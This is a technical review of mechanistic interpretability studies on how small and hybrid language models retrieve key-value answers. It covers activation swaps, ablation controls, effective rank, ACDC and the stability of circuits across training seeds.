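To find the layer that retrieves the answer, Zeng and colleagues stopped the model after each layer and checked which of the eight dictionary values it ranked highest. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19 (counting from 0), a full-attention layer. Adding that one layer closed two thirds of the gap between chance and the complete model's accuracy.

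They then took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied one block's output at the final position from the first prompt into the second. When they copied the output of the block just before layer 19 (layers 16 to 18), the model answered the *first* prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the output of any of the other seven blocks had no effect, and neither did copying the output of layers 16 to 18 at the dictionary positions.

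This block could have influenced either the queries or the keys in layer 19's attention. To find out which, the researchers recomputed that attention with either the queries or the keys taken from a run without the block. Normally, the layer attended to the correct entry about 230 times as much as to a typical other entry. This ratio fell to about 120 with the swapped keys and to about 4 with the swapped queries. The linear-attention block therefore builds the query, and the full-attention layer uses it to fetch the answer.

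The block gets the name of the key from its own recurrent state. Copying that state from the other prompt just before the final token redirected 99% of answers, while copying the block's input at the final token redirected none. The model's first block seems only to convert tokens into a form that later layers can use. Removing it cut accuracy to 1%, but replacing it with a linear map that treats every token separately caused no loss of retrieval.

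Cheng and colleagues found that restoring the attention key at the value's position in Qwen3.5-4B recovered nearly all of the lost retrieval. In Qwen3.5-9B, layers 16 to 18 hardly affect the attention keys, so an earlier block probably records each dictionary key at its value's position.

In Qwen3.5-9B, copying layer 16, 17 or 18 alone never changed the answer, but copying all three together almost always did, so a search that tested one layer at a time would have missed their effect.

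Zeng and colleagues also moved a query-building block from Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 4.0-1B, a hybrid from a different developer that uses a form of Mamba. Granite answered 1% of questions correctly with its own block removed and 92% with the Qwen block in its place. Linear maps connected the block to Granite, and neither model's weights were changed. A linear map without the block's recurrence reached only 24%.

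### When other components hide the effect

Removing layers 16 to 18 from Qwen3.5-9B left its accuracy on these prompts at 100%. But layer 19's attention to the correct entry fell from 83% to 6%, and the correct value's lead over an alternative fell by about half, from 23.8 to 11.6 logits. Later full-attention layers still retrieved the answer, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the removed layers play a part in retrieval. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less redundancy, removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13%.

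*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes the same pattern in a small transformer trained on copying rules. For one rule, the second layer's attention was sufficient for the task but not necessary. Removing it barely reduced accuracy, yet restoring its keys and values on a corrupted prompt brought accuracy back to its original level.

Redundancy can also make a swap fail. Granite 4.0-7B retrieves the answer in two full-attention layers, each with its own query-building block. When Zeng and colleagues copied only the first block, the first of these layers put 80% of its attention on the other prompt's entry, but the answer changed in at most 6% of cases because the second layer's query was still for the original key. Copying both blocks redirected 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the wording of the prompt.

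*The Hydra Effect* (2023) gave this kind of compensation its name, after finding that when researchers disable one attention layer, another increases its effect. A common explanation is that the model has dormant backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for them by measuring how much more a head matters once the main heads are disabled. In GPT-2 small, this measure ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model.

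Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on. They treat a swap as one point on a scale. If a component's activation is *a* on the original prompt and *a*′ on the other, they set it to

*a*(λ) = (*a* + *a*′)/2 + λ(*a* − *a*′)/2

At λ = 1 the model is unchanged, at λ = −1 the swap is complete, and at λ = 0 the component no longer distinguishes the two prompts.

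Suppose a main component adds 5λ to the score of the correct answer, and a later component always subtracts 2λ. The original score, at λ = 1, is 5 − 2 = 3. At λ = 0 both contributions vanish, so the score falls by 3, although the main component had been adding 5. The difference of 2 arises because the later component no longer subtracts anything, but it could be mistaken for the effect of a backup component.

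Graded swaps can help separate the two explanations. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then take over, while a standing counterweight's contribution should change linearly. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably with λ, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the points halfway between fairly well, though a gentle curve might have predicted them too. In GPT-2 small's two-name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test changed linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

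Zeng and colleagues propose that in Qwen3.5-9B, the linear-attention blocks after layer 19 always carry a weaker signal about which entry the question names. The stronger signal from layers 16 to 18 normally overrides it, but without those layers, the weaker one is enough for the later full-attention layers to find the value. This explanation needs neither a switch nor a counterweight.

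## Finding the attention heads that do the retrieving

A researcher who swaps activations must first decide which components to swap. Xu's 51-million-parameter models have 8 layers of 16 heads, or 128 heads in total. Testing these one at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other, but there are about 10.7 million possible sets of four. A practical search therefore starts with measurements that take little compute and suggest a few candidates.

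Xu proposes such a search in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. It has three steps:

1. Measure how varied each head's output is across many prompts, and rank the heads by this measure over the course of training.
2. Keep the heads that attend strongly from the query position to the position of the answer.
3. Ablate these heads as a group. Compare the damage with the effect of ablating equally many random heads in the same layers, and with the effect of ablating every head in those layers.

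### Effective rank

A head that supplies the code word must produce different outputs for "maple" and "river". To look for this variation, Xu runs a model on 2,000 code-word prompts and saves each head's output at the position where the model must answer. Each output has 32 numbers, so each head's results form a table with 2,000 rows and 32 columns.

A singular value decomposition splits this table into at most 32 perpendicular directions. The singular value *σ*<sub>i</sub> measures how far the outputs extend along direction *i*, and the share of that direction is

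*p*<sub>i</sub> = *σ*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *σ*<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup>

The *effective rank* is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

*R* = exp(−Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

If four directions have equal shares of 0.25, *R* is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, and *R* falls to about 2.6 because one direction dominates, even though the outputs still use all four.

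Xu calls this entropy-based measure the participation ratio, a name that usually refers to 1/Σ*p*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>. For the unequal shares, the usual formula gives 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The usual ratio is never larger than the entropy-based measure, and the two agree when all the nonzero shares are equal (*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, 2024). The usual ratio is also more sensitive to dominant directions (*BenchScope*, 2026). Xu's numbers are therefore not directly comparable with participation ratios from other papers.

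A head that gives the same output on every prompt has an effective rank of 1, because the formula does not subtract the average output. The maximum here is 32. A high value does not show that a head carries the code word, since the variation could come from anything that differs between prompts, including the filler. The measure also ignores output size, so a head can score high even if its outputs are too small to affect the answer. Xu treats effective rank only as a general sign of specialisation.

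To rank heads over a whole training run, Xu adds up their effective ranks across checkpoints:

*I* = Σ<sub>t</sub> max(*R*<sub>t</sub> − 1, 0) × Δ ln(tokens<sub>t</sub>)

The last factor is the increase in the logarithm of the number of training tokens since the previous checkpoint, so every doubling of the training data counts equally. Between steps 800 and 10,000, for example, the number of tokens grows 12.5-fold, so its logarithm increases by about 2.5. A head with an effective rank of 22 throughout this period adds about 53 to its total, while one with an effective rank of 2 adds 2.5.

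A simpler method ranks each head by the difference between its highest and lowest effective rank. This can mislead in some larger models, where first-layer heads start with varied outputs because their attention is random, and then lose that variety. However, Xu used the simpler method for the TinyStories models.

### Attention selectivity

The second step brings in the task. *Attention selectivity* compares a head's attention to a chosen target with its attention to an average other position:

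selectivity = attention to the target / average attention to another position

For the code-word test, the target is the position of the code word. For models trained on ordinary text, Xu checks six standard kinds of target, such as the previous token, the first token, and the token that an induction head would attend to. Xu assigns a head to one of these types if its selectivity is at least 30, and counts it as part of an induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50.

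Suppose a head puts 20% of its attention on one target in a sequence of 256 tokens. The other 255 positions receive 0.31% each on average, so the selectivity is about 64. With 99% on the target it would be about 25,000, and with 99.9% about 255,000. Among very focused heads, a tenfold difference in selectivity can come from a difference of less than one percentage point in attention on the target.

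Xu's printed formula has a different denominator, 1/(*T* − *k*), where *T* is the number of tokens and *k* the number of target positions. With one target in 256 tokens, that formula can't give a selectivity above 255. But Xu reports selectivities in the tens of thousands and higher, so Xu must have divided by the measured average instead.

### Ablation and its controls

Good scores on both measures justify testing a head, but they don't establish that it affects the model's performance. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) gives examples of errors in both directions. At an early checkpoint of Pythia 1B, a group of heads had a selectivity of 74 for the previous token and an effective rank of 32, but removing them did not lower accuracy and even reduced the loss. In an early version of OLMo 1B, heads that would later attend to the first token had a selectivity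 of only 0.6 for it, yet removing them lowered accuracy clearly more than removing random heads.

The *matched-random control* uses randomly chosen non-candidate heads from the same layers as the candidates, because some layers affect the output more than others.

One random set may not be typical, however. In an induction test on Pythia 1B, removing Xu's original control heads *raised* accuracy from about 4% to 36%. Eight other random sets gave an average of 8%, ranging from 0.65% to 28%. Xu could not find a consistent explanation. Later experiments therefore use several random sets and express the result as

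*z* = (candidates' effect − mean effect of the random sets) / standard deviation of the random sets

A high *z* does not necessarily mean a large effect, because *z* also depends on how much the random sets vary. In one test on OLMo 1B, removing the candidates increased the loss by 1.44, while removing five random sets changed it by −0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.043. This gives a *z* of about 36. In another test on the same model, removing the candidates increased the loss by more, 1.85, but *z* was only 1.8 because the random sets averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.69. With only five random sets, the candidates would also have a one in six chance of increasing the loss the most even if they were just another random set.

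Controls in the earliest layers need particular care. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested ten random sets of heads and found that their effects vary widely when the candidate heads are in the first two layers. In OLMo 1B, removing five chosen heads cut accuracy at continuing ordered sequences by 81 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layer cut it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1.

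The other comparison removes every head in the candidates' layers. Xu calls this the upper bound, though it is not strict. In OLMo 1B, removing five first-layer heads increased the loss by slightly more than removing all sixteen (1.85 against 1.78). Removing whole layers of heads also disrupts much else in the model, so the comparison shows roughly how much damage is possible, but not which heads cause it.

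The choice of measure can also change how important the heads appear. In one test on Pythia 1B, removing nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu concludes that later layers make up for much of the damage, and recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure. A simpler explanation is possible, because the loss could change so little only if the other tokens' logits fell by nearly as much overall, and an equal drop in all the logits doesn't affect the probabilities. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads did matter, but the drop of 3.00 exaggerates how much. The logit difference avoids this problem because a shift common to both answers cancels out.

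### Zero and mean ablation

To ablate a head, a researcher has to put something in place of its output. *Zero ablation* uses zeros. *Mean ablation* uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output on prompt *x* into two parts:

output(*x*) = *μ* + *δ*(*x*)

Here *μ* is the average and *δ*(*x*) is the part that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only *δ*(*x*).

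The constant part of a head's output can matter a great deal without carrying any information about the prompt. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives Neel Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Later layers come to depend on that 100, so setting it to zero can ruin the model's output. In the same paper, replacing the outputs of a small model's first-layer heads with their means raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so their contribution barely depended on the input.

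Researchers have several other options, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares:

| Method | What replaces the head's output |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zeros |
| Mean ablation | the average output over many prompts |
| Resample ablation | the output on another, randomly chosen prompt |
| Counterfactual ablation | the output on a matched prompt with a different answer |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that harms the model's performance least |

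Counterfactual ablation is an interchange intervention.

Li and Subramani see no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. A circuit therefore needs more components to keep working when everything outside it is set to zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits retained accuracies of 14% to 68% under mean ablation, while zero ablation caused a near-total collapse in the larger models. However, mean ablation can be too mild to be useful. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation partly because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

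The reference set used to compute the mean affects what the test shows. If the set contains code-word prompts, the average output can still indicate that a code word should come next, and the ablation then removes only the information about which word it is. Using ordinary stories instead may remove both pieces of information.

### Four heads in the first layer

The most detailed use of the method is on a 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained with seed 42. The figures here are from the paper's tables, which give baseline accuracies of 98.2% at step 800 and 84.3% at step 4,000. The paper's text and one of its captions give about 50% and about 96% for those steps.

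Between steps 200 and 1,000, as the model learned the task, the effective ranks of first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 (counting from 0) rose from about 2 to between 22 and 25. The effective rank of head 11 rose by much less, and that of every other head in the model rose by less than 10.

| First-layer head | Lowest effective rank | Highest effective rank | Attention on the code word at step 4,000 |
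|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 21.7 | 14.6% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 24.7 | 13.9% |
| 14 | 1.6 | 24.4 | 22.8% |
| 15 | 2.7 | 24.1 | 26.8% |
| 11 | 2.7 | 14.6 | 4.1% |

The four heads' selectivity for the code word ranged from 42 to 95, compared with 2 to 18 for the other twelve first-layer heads. Head 11 attended no more to the code word than many of the others did, so its output probably became more varied for some other reason. Only heads 14 and 15 would qualify under the threshold of 50 that Xu uses for induction circuits.

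Xu emphasises that effective rank picked out these heads without using the correct answers as labels, but the method still requires a researcher to know the task and roughly when the model learns it. To get this result, Xu ran the model on code-word prompts, read the outputs at the position of the answer, and looked at the period when accuracy was rising.

Xu then set the heads' outputs to zero. The table shows the results at step 4,000. Story loss is the average of −ln *p* over the held-out text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The out-of-distribution test has longer gaps and added distractors.

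| Heads removed from the first layer | Code-word test | Out-of-distribution test | Story loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 22.1% | 1.706 |
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 15.1% | 12.9% | 1.823 |
| 3 only | 83.1% | 21.7% | 1.712 |
| 6 only | 80.7% | 21.0% | 1.740 |
| 14 only | 77.2% | 18.1% | 1.715 |
| 15 only | 59.6% | 17.9% | 1.725 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 7 (matched control) | 84.7% | 34.0% | 1.802 |
| A random set | 83.1% | 20.4% | 1.754 |
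| All 16 | 12.9% | 13.2% | 3.963 |

Removing the four heads lowered accuracy on the code-word test by 69 percentage points, while neither control lowered it by more than about one. There are 495 ways to choose four of the other twelve heads, so two controls can't show the full range of outcomes. But chance is unlikely to explain the result, because the effect is so large and the controls stayed so close to the baseline. Removing the four heads also lowered accuracy at other checkpoints, from 98.2% to 39.6% at step 800 and from 99.5% to 17.3% at step 10,000.

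The single-head results suggest that the heads can partly replace each other. Removing them one at a time lowers accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points, which add up to only about 37. One reason may be that the heads carry overlapping information. Another is that accuracy falls only when the correct word is no longer the model's top prediction, so the model can lose some of the signal and still answer correctly.

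Removing head 3 alone did no more damage than removing the random set. The evidence for including it in the circuit is therefore its effective rank, its attention and its membership of a group that matters as a whole. Ablating only heads 6, 14 and 15 would show whether head 3 contributes anything that the other three don't.

The damage is specific to retrieval, but these heads also do other work. Removing them raised the story loss by 0.117, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 11%. The matched control raised the loss by 0.096, or about 9% in the same terms. At step 800, removing the four heads raised the loss by 0.098, more than twice as much as either control did. The figures support the claim that these heads matter to retrieval, and that they matter to the stories at least as much as other first-layer heads do. This is weaker than Xu's conclusion that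 the heads mainly serve the code-word task and not general language modelling.

The out-of-distribution evidence depends on the checkpoint. At step 800, removing the four heads lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 18.7%, while removing the matched control heads left it at 93.5%. By step 4,000, baseline accuracy was only 22.1%. Removing the four heads lowered it by 9 points, but removing the control heads raised it by 12. Xu does not explain this increase. Perhaps the control heads were responding to the distractors.

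Xu also argues that the other twelve first-layer heads contribute almost nothing to the task, since removing all sixteen hurt the code-word test only slightly more than removing the four. But removing the four had already left little accuracy to lose. A better test would remove the twelve and keep the four. At step 800, accuracy fell to 39.6% when the four were removed and to 13.5% when all sixteen were, so some of the other heads could help at that stage. However, removing all sixteen also damages the model in general, which weakens this comparison.

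The four heads also do not account for every correct answer. Without them, the model still got 15.1% right at step 4,000, about 77 times the accuracy of guessing among 512 words. Even without any first-layer attention, it got 12.9% right, so later layers must be able to find some of the code words.

### What the heads might be passing on

Most of the four heads' attention goes to positions other than the code word, but the code word can still dominate the part of their output that varies. The other positions number about 250, and each receives only around 0.3%. Suppose that the attention values at all positions are equally large and point in random directions. The contributions from the other positions then mostly cancel and leave a vector of length

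0.003 × √250 ≈ 0.05

in units of one attention value. The code word contributes 0.14 to 0.27, about three to six times as much. Real attention values are not random, so this shows only that a small share of attention could be enough.

Because Xu used zero ablation, the model may have failed only because it lost a constant it had learned to expect. Effective rank limits how far this can explain the result. The constant part of a head's output lies along a single direction, and if the effective rank is about 22 out of a possible 32, no direction can account for more than roughly 28% of the output's squared size. Most of what the heads lost when Xu ablated them at step 800 therefore varied from prompt to prompt. Losing the constant could still have contributed to the damage, and the varying part may not encode the code word.

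An interchange intervention would directly test whether the four heads carry the identity of the word. If they do, moving their outputs from a prompt with "river" into one with "maple" should make the model answer "river". Xu's experiments do not include this swap.

Even a successful swap would not show whether the heads match the code word to its key or simply detect any code word, regardless of its key.

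### Comparison with automated circuit discovery

Other methods search for a circuit by intervening from the start. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which works on the connections between components. It starts at the model's output and moves backwards. At each component, it replaces one incoming connection at a time with its activation from a corrupted prompt, then measures how much the model's predictions change. It deletes the connection permanently if

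*D*(*G*, *H*<sub>new</sub>) − *D*(*G*, *H*) < *τ*

where *G* is the full model, *H* the current circuit, *H*<sub>new</sub> the circuit without that connection, and *τ* a threshold that the researcher chooses. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions is from another.

One test of ACDC used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a year after 1517. ACDC kept 68 of the model's connections, out of about 32,000, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

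ACDC shows which components pass information to which, while Xu's method only lists heads and leaves out the MLPs. Researchers using ACDC also don't have to guess which tokens the important heads will attend to. But ACDC must test nearly every connection separately, whereas a single pass over the prompts gives the attention of every head. ACDC also needs a trained model and usually a suitable set of corrupted prompts. Xu presents effective rank and the attention screen as a quick filter to use before methods that take this much computation.

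The choice of corrupted prompts can decide whether ACDC works, and zero ablation is not always worse than using them. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms. It did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but when it replaced them with zeros, it recovered the circuit perfectly in at least one of the two models.

Another question is how to recognise a good circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits produced by ACDC. On one group of tasks, the worse circuit had the better divergence score in 20.6% of pairs. Like Xu's ranking, the method in *Beyond Patching* (2026) does not start from a target task. It identified seven heads in GPT-2 small that mattered for choosing between two names, and six of them belonged to the circuit known from earlier work.

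Redundant heads are a difficulty for ACDC too. In the seed-42 model, removing head 3 alone lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points, so ACDC might delete its connections early. The remaining three heads would then have less backup and look more important. Conmy and colleagues found in one case that the order of the tests changed the result. When several heads overlap, the circuit ACDC returns may therefore be only one of several that would work.

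## Whether separate training runs learn the same circuit

The four first-layer heads that supply the code word come from a single training run. A model trained from another seed may do the same task with different heads, in different layers, or by a different method.

### Three kinds of sameness

Whether two runs have learned the same circuit depends on what one compares.

| What the runs share | Example | Evidence |
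|---|---|---|
| Head number | first-layer head 14 matters in both | lists of the important heads |
| Role | each has a head that attends to the value and copies it | attention patterns and ablations |
| Algorithm | both record the key at the value's position and match it later | interchange interventions |

Two models can have components with the same role but use different algorithms. For example, induction and direct retrieval both end with a component that brings the value to the query position. Two models can also both use induction but do the matching in different layers.

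Head numbers are a poor basis for comparing independent runs, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. The 16 heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream, and their order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the weights of head 3 and head 7, for example, would leave the model's function unchanged. Each layer has 16!, or about 21 trillion, equivalent orderings, and random starting weights make them all equally likely. A retrieval head is therefore equally likely to have any of the 16 numbers in a given run. Layer numbers do carry meaning, because a layer can read only what earlier layers have written. Head numbers can also be compared between models that share their starting weights, such as checkpoints of one run.

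Researchers often measure the overlap between two sets of components, *A* and *B*, with the *Jaccard index*:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two circuits of four heads share two heads, they contain six different heads in total, so *J* is 2/6, or 0.33. Two random sets of four heads out of 128 share 4 × 4/128 = 0.125 heads on average, and about 88% of such pairs share none. Because heads are numbered arbitrarily, two of Xu's runs would usually have no head numbers in common, so finding none is not evidence that the runs work differently.

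How much an index shows depends on this baseline. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares the connections in circuits for the two-name task across three seeds. The typical index was 0.53, about 205 times what random sets of the same sizes would give. These seeds seem to affect only a later training stage applied to one model, so the numbering stays comparable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a higher index, 0.78 to 0.80, for repeated searches of the same checkpoint, but random sets of that size would score 0.75 to 0.77.

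Circuits can also differ because of the search used to find them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes 330 circuits that researchers found in one model, GPT-2 small, by varying the search settings. Together the circuits used 464 of the model's 32,491 connections, but only 7 connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A researcher who searches two models once each therefore cannot tell how much of the difference between their circuits comes from the models rather than the search.

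Comparing the roles of heads across runs requires a description of each head that doesn't depend on its number. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) uses each head's attention-score matrices. Each entry relates two tokens of a text, so it means the same thing in every run, whereas a direction in the residual stream can represent different things in different runs.

### Six runs of the code-word model

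Xu trained the 51-million-parameter design from six seeds and selected the heads whose effective rank changed most during training. The table lists them by layer, with heads numbered from 0.

| Seed | First layer | Sixth layer | Seventh layer | Eighth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3, 6, 14, 15 | – | – | – |
| 271 | – | – | 1, 10 | 9, 15 |
| 149 | – | – | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 13 |
| 256 | – | 10 | 2, 4 | 6, 13 |
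| 123 | – | 5 | 5, 11 | 2, 4, 13 |
| 314 | – | 7, 14, 15 | – | 0, 5 |

In five of the six runs, all the selected heads are in the last three of the eight layers. The exception is seed 42, the run that Xu analysed in most detail.

Selected heads share a number across runs no more often than one would expect by chance, though some numbers recur, such as head 13 in the eighth layer, which Xu selected in three runs. If two runs have *a* and *b* selected heads in the same layer, random numbering would give them *ab*/16 in common on average. Summed over all layers and pairs of runs, this gives 5.1 expected matches, and the table contains 5.

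The selection of heads is less certain outside seed 42. The selected heads' effective rank varied by 20 to 23 during training in seed 42, but by only 9 to 11 in seeds 271 and 149. Xu describes a wide gap between selected and unselected heads, but says the unselected heads varied by at most 14, so effective rank alone does not separate the two groups in every run.

Ablation could confirm the selection of heads, but Xu's tables give ablation results only for seeds 42 and 271. According to a figure caption, in all six runs, removing a run's own heads ruins its accuracy and removing another run's heads has no effect, but the table for seed 271 contradicts this.

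| Heads removed from seed 271 at step 2,000 | Code-word accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.6% |
| Its own four, in the seventh and eighth layers | 27.3% |
| The four from seed 42, in the first layer | 25.1% |
| Random heads in the seventh and eighth layers | 51.8% |

Removing seed 42's heads from seed 271 hurt it about as much as removing seed 271's own heads, but removing seed 271's heads from seed 42 lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point at any of three checkpoints.

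Xu concludes that both runs use the same four first-layer heads, and that seed 271 also uses late ones. This would be a remarkable coincidence, because if seed 271 had its own group of four retrieval heads among the 16 in the first layer, the chance of their having the same numbers as seed 42's would be 1 in 1,820. An unrelated group would share one head with seed 42's on average, which might explain part of the damage. Alternatively, removing almost any four first-layer heads may damage seed 271, because later layers depend on the first layer in some general way. Removing random first-layer heads made little difference in seed 42, but Xu reports no such control for seed 271. Removing several random sets of four from its first layer would help to distinguish these explanations.

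It would also help to remove the early and late heads of seed 271 together. If the early heads prepare information for the late ones, removing both groups should lower accuracy only slightly more than removing one. If each group retrieves the code word independently, accuracy should fall much further.

The two runs were also at different stages when Xu tested them. The tested checkpoints of seed 42 answered between 84% and 99.5% of the prompts correctly, but seed 271 answered barely half, so its circuit may still have been forming.

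Xu suggests that seed 271's broader circuit generalises better, because seed 271 scored 66% on the out-of-distribution test and seed 42 only 33%. Two runs are too few to establish this. The comparison also depends on the checkpoint, since seed 42 had scored 93.9% on the same test at step 800.

The layers the heads are in do not show whether the runs share an algorithm either. Seed 42's first-layer heads do direct retrieval. Heads in the seventh and eighth layers could use induction, but these prompts don't require it. To find out, a researcher would have to change the words before the code word in each run and swap activations at the code word's position.

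### Six models that match words to names

The prompts in *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* do require a key, because the model has to return the word paired with one of several names. The main experiment covers six transformers, each with two layers of two heads and a stream of 64 numbers. Three, with seeds 0, 1 and 2, trained on lists of three pairs for 150 *epochs*, or passes through the training data. The other three used the same seeds but followed a curriculum of 30 epochs with two pairs, 30 with a mixture, and 90 with three pairs. All six finished with almost perfect accuracy on new lists and at least 98% on lists of four pairs.

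The study gives every head a routing score for how well it finds the right place in the list and a copying score for how well it passes on the word at that place. It also removes heads one at a time. The table shows the results at the end of training.

| Run | Most damaging head to remove | Fall in accuracy | Best routing head | Best copying head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, seed 0 | layer 1, head 0 | 81 points | layer 2, head 1 | layer 2, head 1 |
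| Curriculum, seed 1 | layer 1, head 0 | 45 points | layer 2, head 1 | layer 2, head 1 |
| Curriculum, seed 2 | layer 2, head 0 | 79 points | layer 2, head 0 | layer 2, head 0 |
| No curriculum, seed 0 | layer 1, head 0 | 70 points | layer 2, head 0 | layer 2, head 1 |
| No curriculum, seed 1 | layer 1, head 0 | 73 points | layer 2, head 0 | layer 2, head 0 |
| No curriculum, seed 2 | layer 1, head 1 | 68 points | layer 2, head 0 | layer 2, head 0 |

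The retrieval role is stable across runs, with the best routing and copying heads always in the second layer. A supporting head is usually in the first layer, but its position varies more. The study concludes that the models share a pattern of roles, which it calls a motif, rather than a fixed set of heads.

The role is stable partly because of the design, as the study acknowledges. If a two-layer model uses induction, the first layer has to do the labelling and the second has to do the lookup. Four heads allow few other arrangements, so the result may not hold for deeper models.

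The best routing head differs between runs, but this may not matter much. In the curriculum runs, the routing scores of the four heads had a cosine similarity above 0.97 for every pair of runs, even when different heads scored highest. For example, scores of (0, 0, 0.8, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.98. Both second-layer heads may therefore do much of the routing. The best routing head differed in two of the three pairs of runs that shared a seed. If the seed fixes the starting weights regardless of the curriculum, the runs in each pair began as identical models, so the training data can affect which head routes best.

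The study does not establish what the first-layer head does, but the form of the prompt suggests an answer:

Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Sera linen ; Q Ivo →

"Ivo" comes directly before both "cedar" and the final arrow. A single previous-token head could therefore label the value with its key and also bring the queried name to the position where the model must answer. The second layer would then only need to match the two labels. This would explain why removing one first-layer head does so much damage. A researcher could confirm this by changing the key and restoring the activation at the value, as Arora and colleagues did.

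The ablation results also call for caution. In one run, removing the most important head reduced accuracy to about 19%, lower than a model would get by copying a random word from a list of three or four pairs. The removal must therefore have disrupted more than name matching. A matched-random control would help little here, because each layer has only one other head.

### The matching step and the order of events

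The study also tracks three variables inside the models: the queried name, the slot (which pair in the list matches) and the selected word. By the end of training, linear probes could read the name and the word almost perfectly. Their scores for the slot averaged 46% with the curriculum and 53% without, and never reached the study's 85% threshold. But in four of the six runs, including all three with the curriculum, the model passed a causal test of whether it uses the slot.

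The study concludes that the models spread the slot over many parts of their activations. A simpler explanation is that the slot exists mainly in the attention weights, because a head can copy a word without copying its position.

The next table shows the epoch at which each measure first reached its threshold. Accuracy had to reach 90%, and the other measures had to reach 85% overall and 75% on every type of prompt.

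| Run | Accuracy | Copying | Routing | Causal test of the slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, seed 0 | 28 | 31 | 114 | 99 |
| Curriculum, seed 1 | 15 | 36 | 31 | 122 |
| Curriculum, seed 2 | 37 | 62 | never | 40 |
| No curriculum, seed 0 | 12 | 93 | 122 | 57 |
| No curriculum, seed 1 | 17 | 1 | 17 | never |
| No curriculum, seed 2 | 20 | 17 | 131 | never |

The order in which the measures cross their thresholds varies from run to run. A model can perform a step well before the corresponding measure crosses its threshold. The seed 0 run without a curriculum exceeded 90% accuracy at epoch 12, so it must have been finding the right words long before its routing score crossed the threshold at epoch 122. The study treats each crossing as the point when a measure becomes clean and stable, rather than when the computation begins.

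Changing the 85% threshold to 80% or 90% did not change any of the epochs for copying, routing or the slot. The study cites this as evidence of robustness, but the 75% condition stayed fixed and may have determined the timing. The gaps between saved checkpoints, which widen after epoch 30, could also hide small shifts.

The head that fills a given role can also change within a run. In a pilot run, as accuracy rose from 39% at epoch 23 to 92% at epoch 28, a head in the second layer replaced one in the first as the best copying head. In the main experiment, the best copying head changed an average of 11 times with the curriculum and 3 times without it.

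The study applies these measures to the model that memorised a single story, to check that they do not detect a retrieval circuit in every model. None of the measures of accuracy, routing, copying or causal use convincingly crossed its threshold in that model. This rules out the most obvious false positives. A stricter control would be a model that passes a retrieval test by using a shortcut, because it would also contain heads that find and copy words.

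### Competing places for the same algorithm

An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so one can form in several places in a model with more than two layers. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) examined which circuit forms in a transformer with three layers, one head per layer and no MLPs, as it learns to look up a token in a list of four pairs. In this model, the circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3.

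They confined training to seven directions in the space of weights, each of which controls one elementary step, such as attending to the previous token in layer 1. All but two of these started at zero:

- *β*, which lets layer 2 match labels written by layer 1
- *β*″, which lets layer 3 match labels written by layer 2

Musat and colleagues ran training several thousand times, setting both starting strengths to random values between 0 and 0.6. After training, they kept only one circuit at a time and called the one with the lowest loss the winner.

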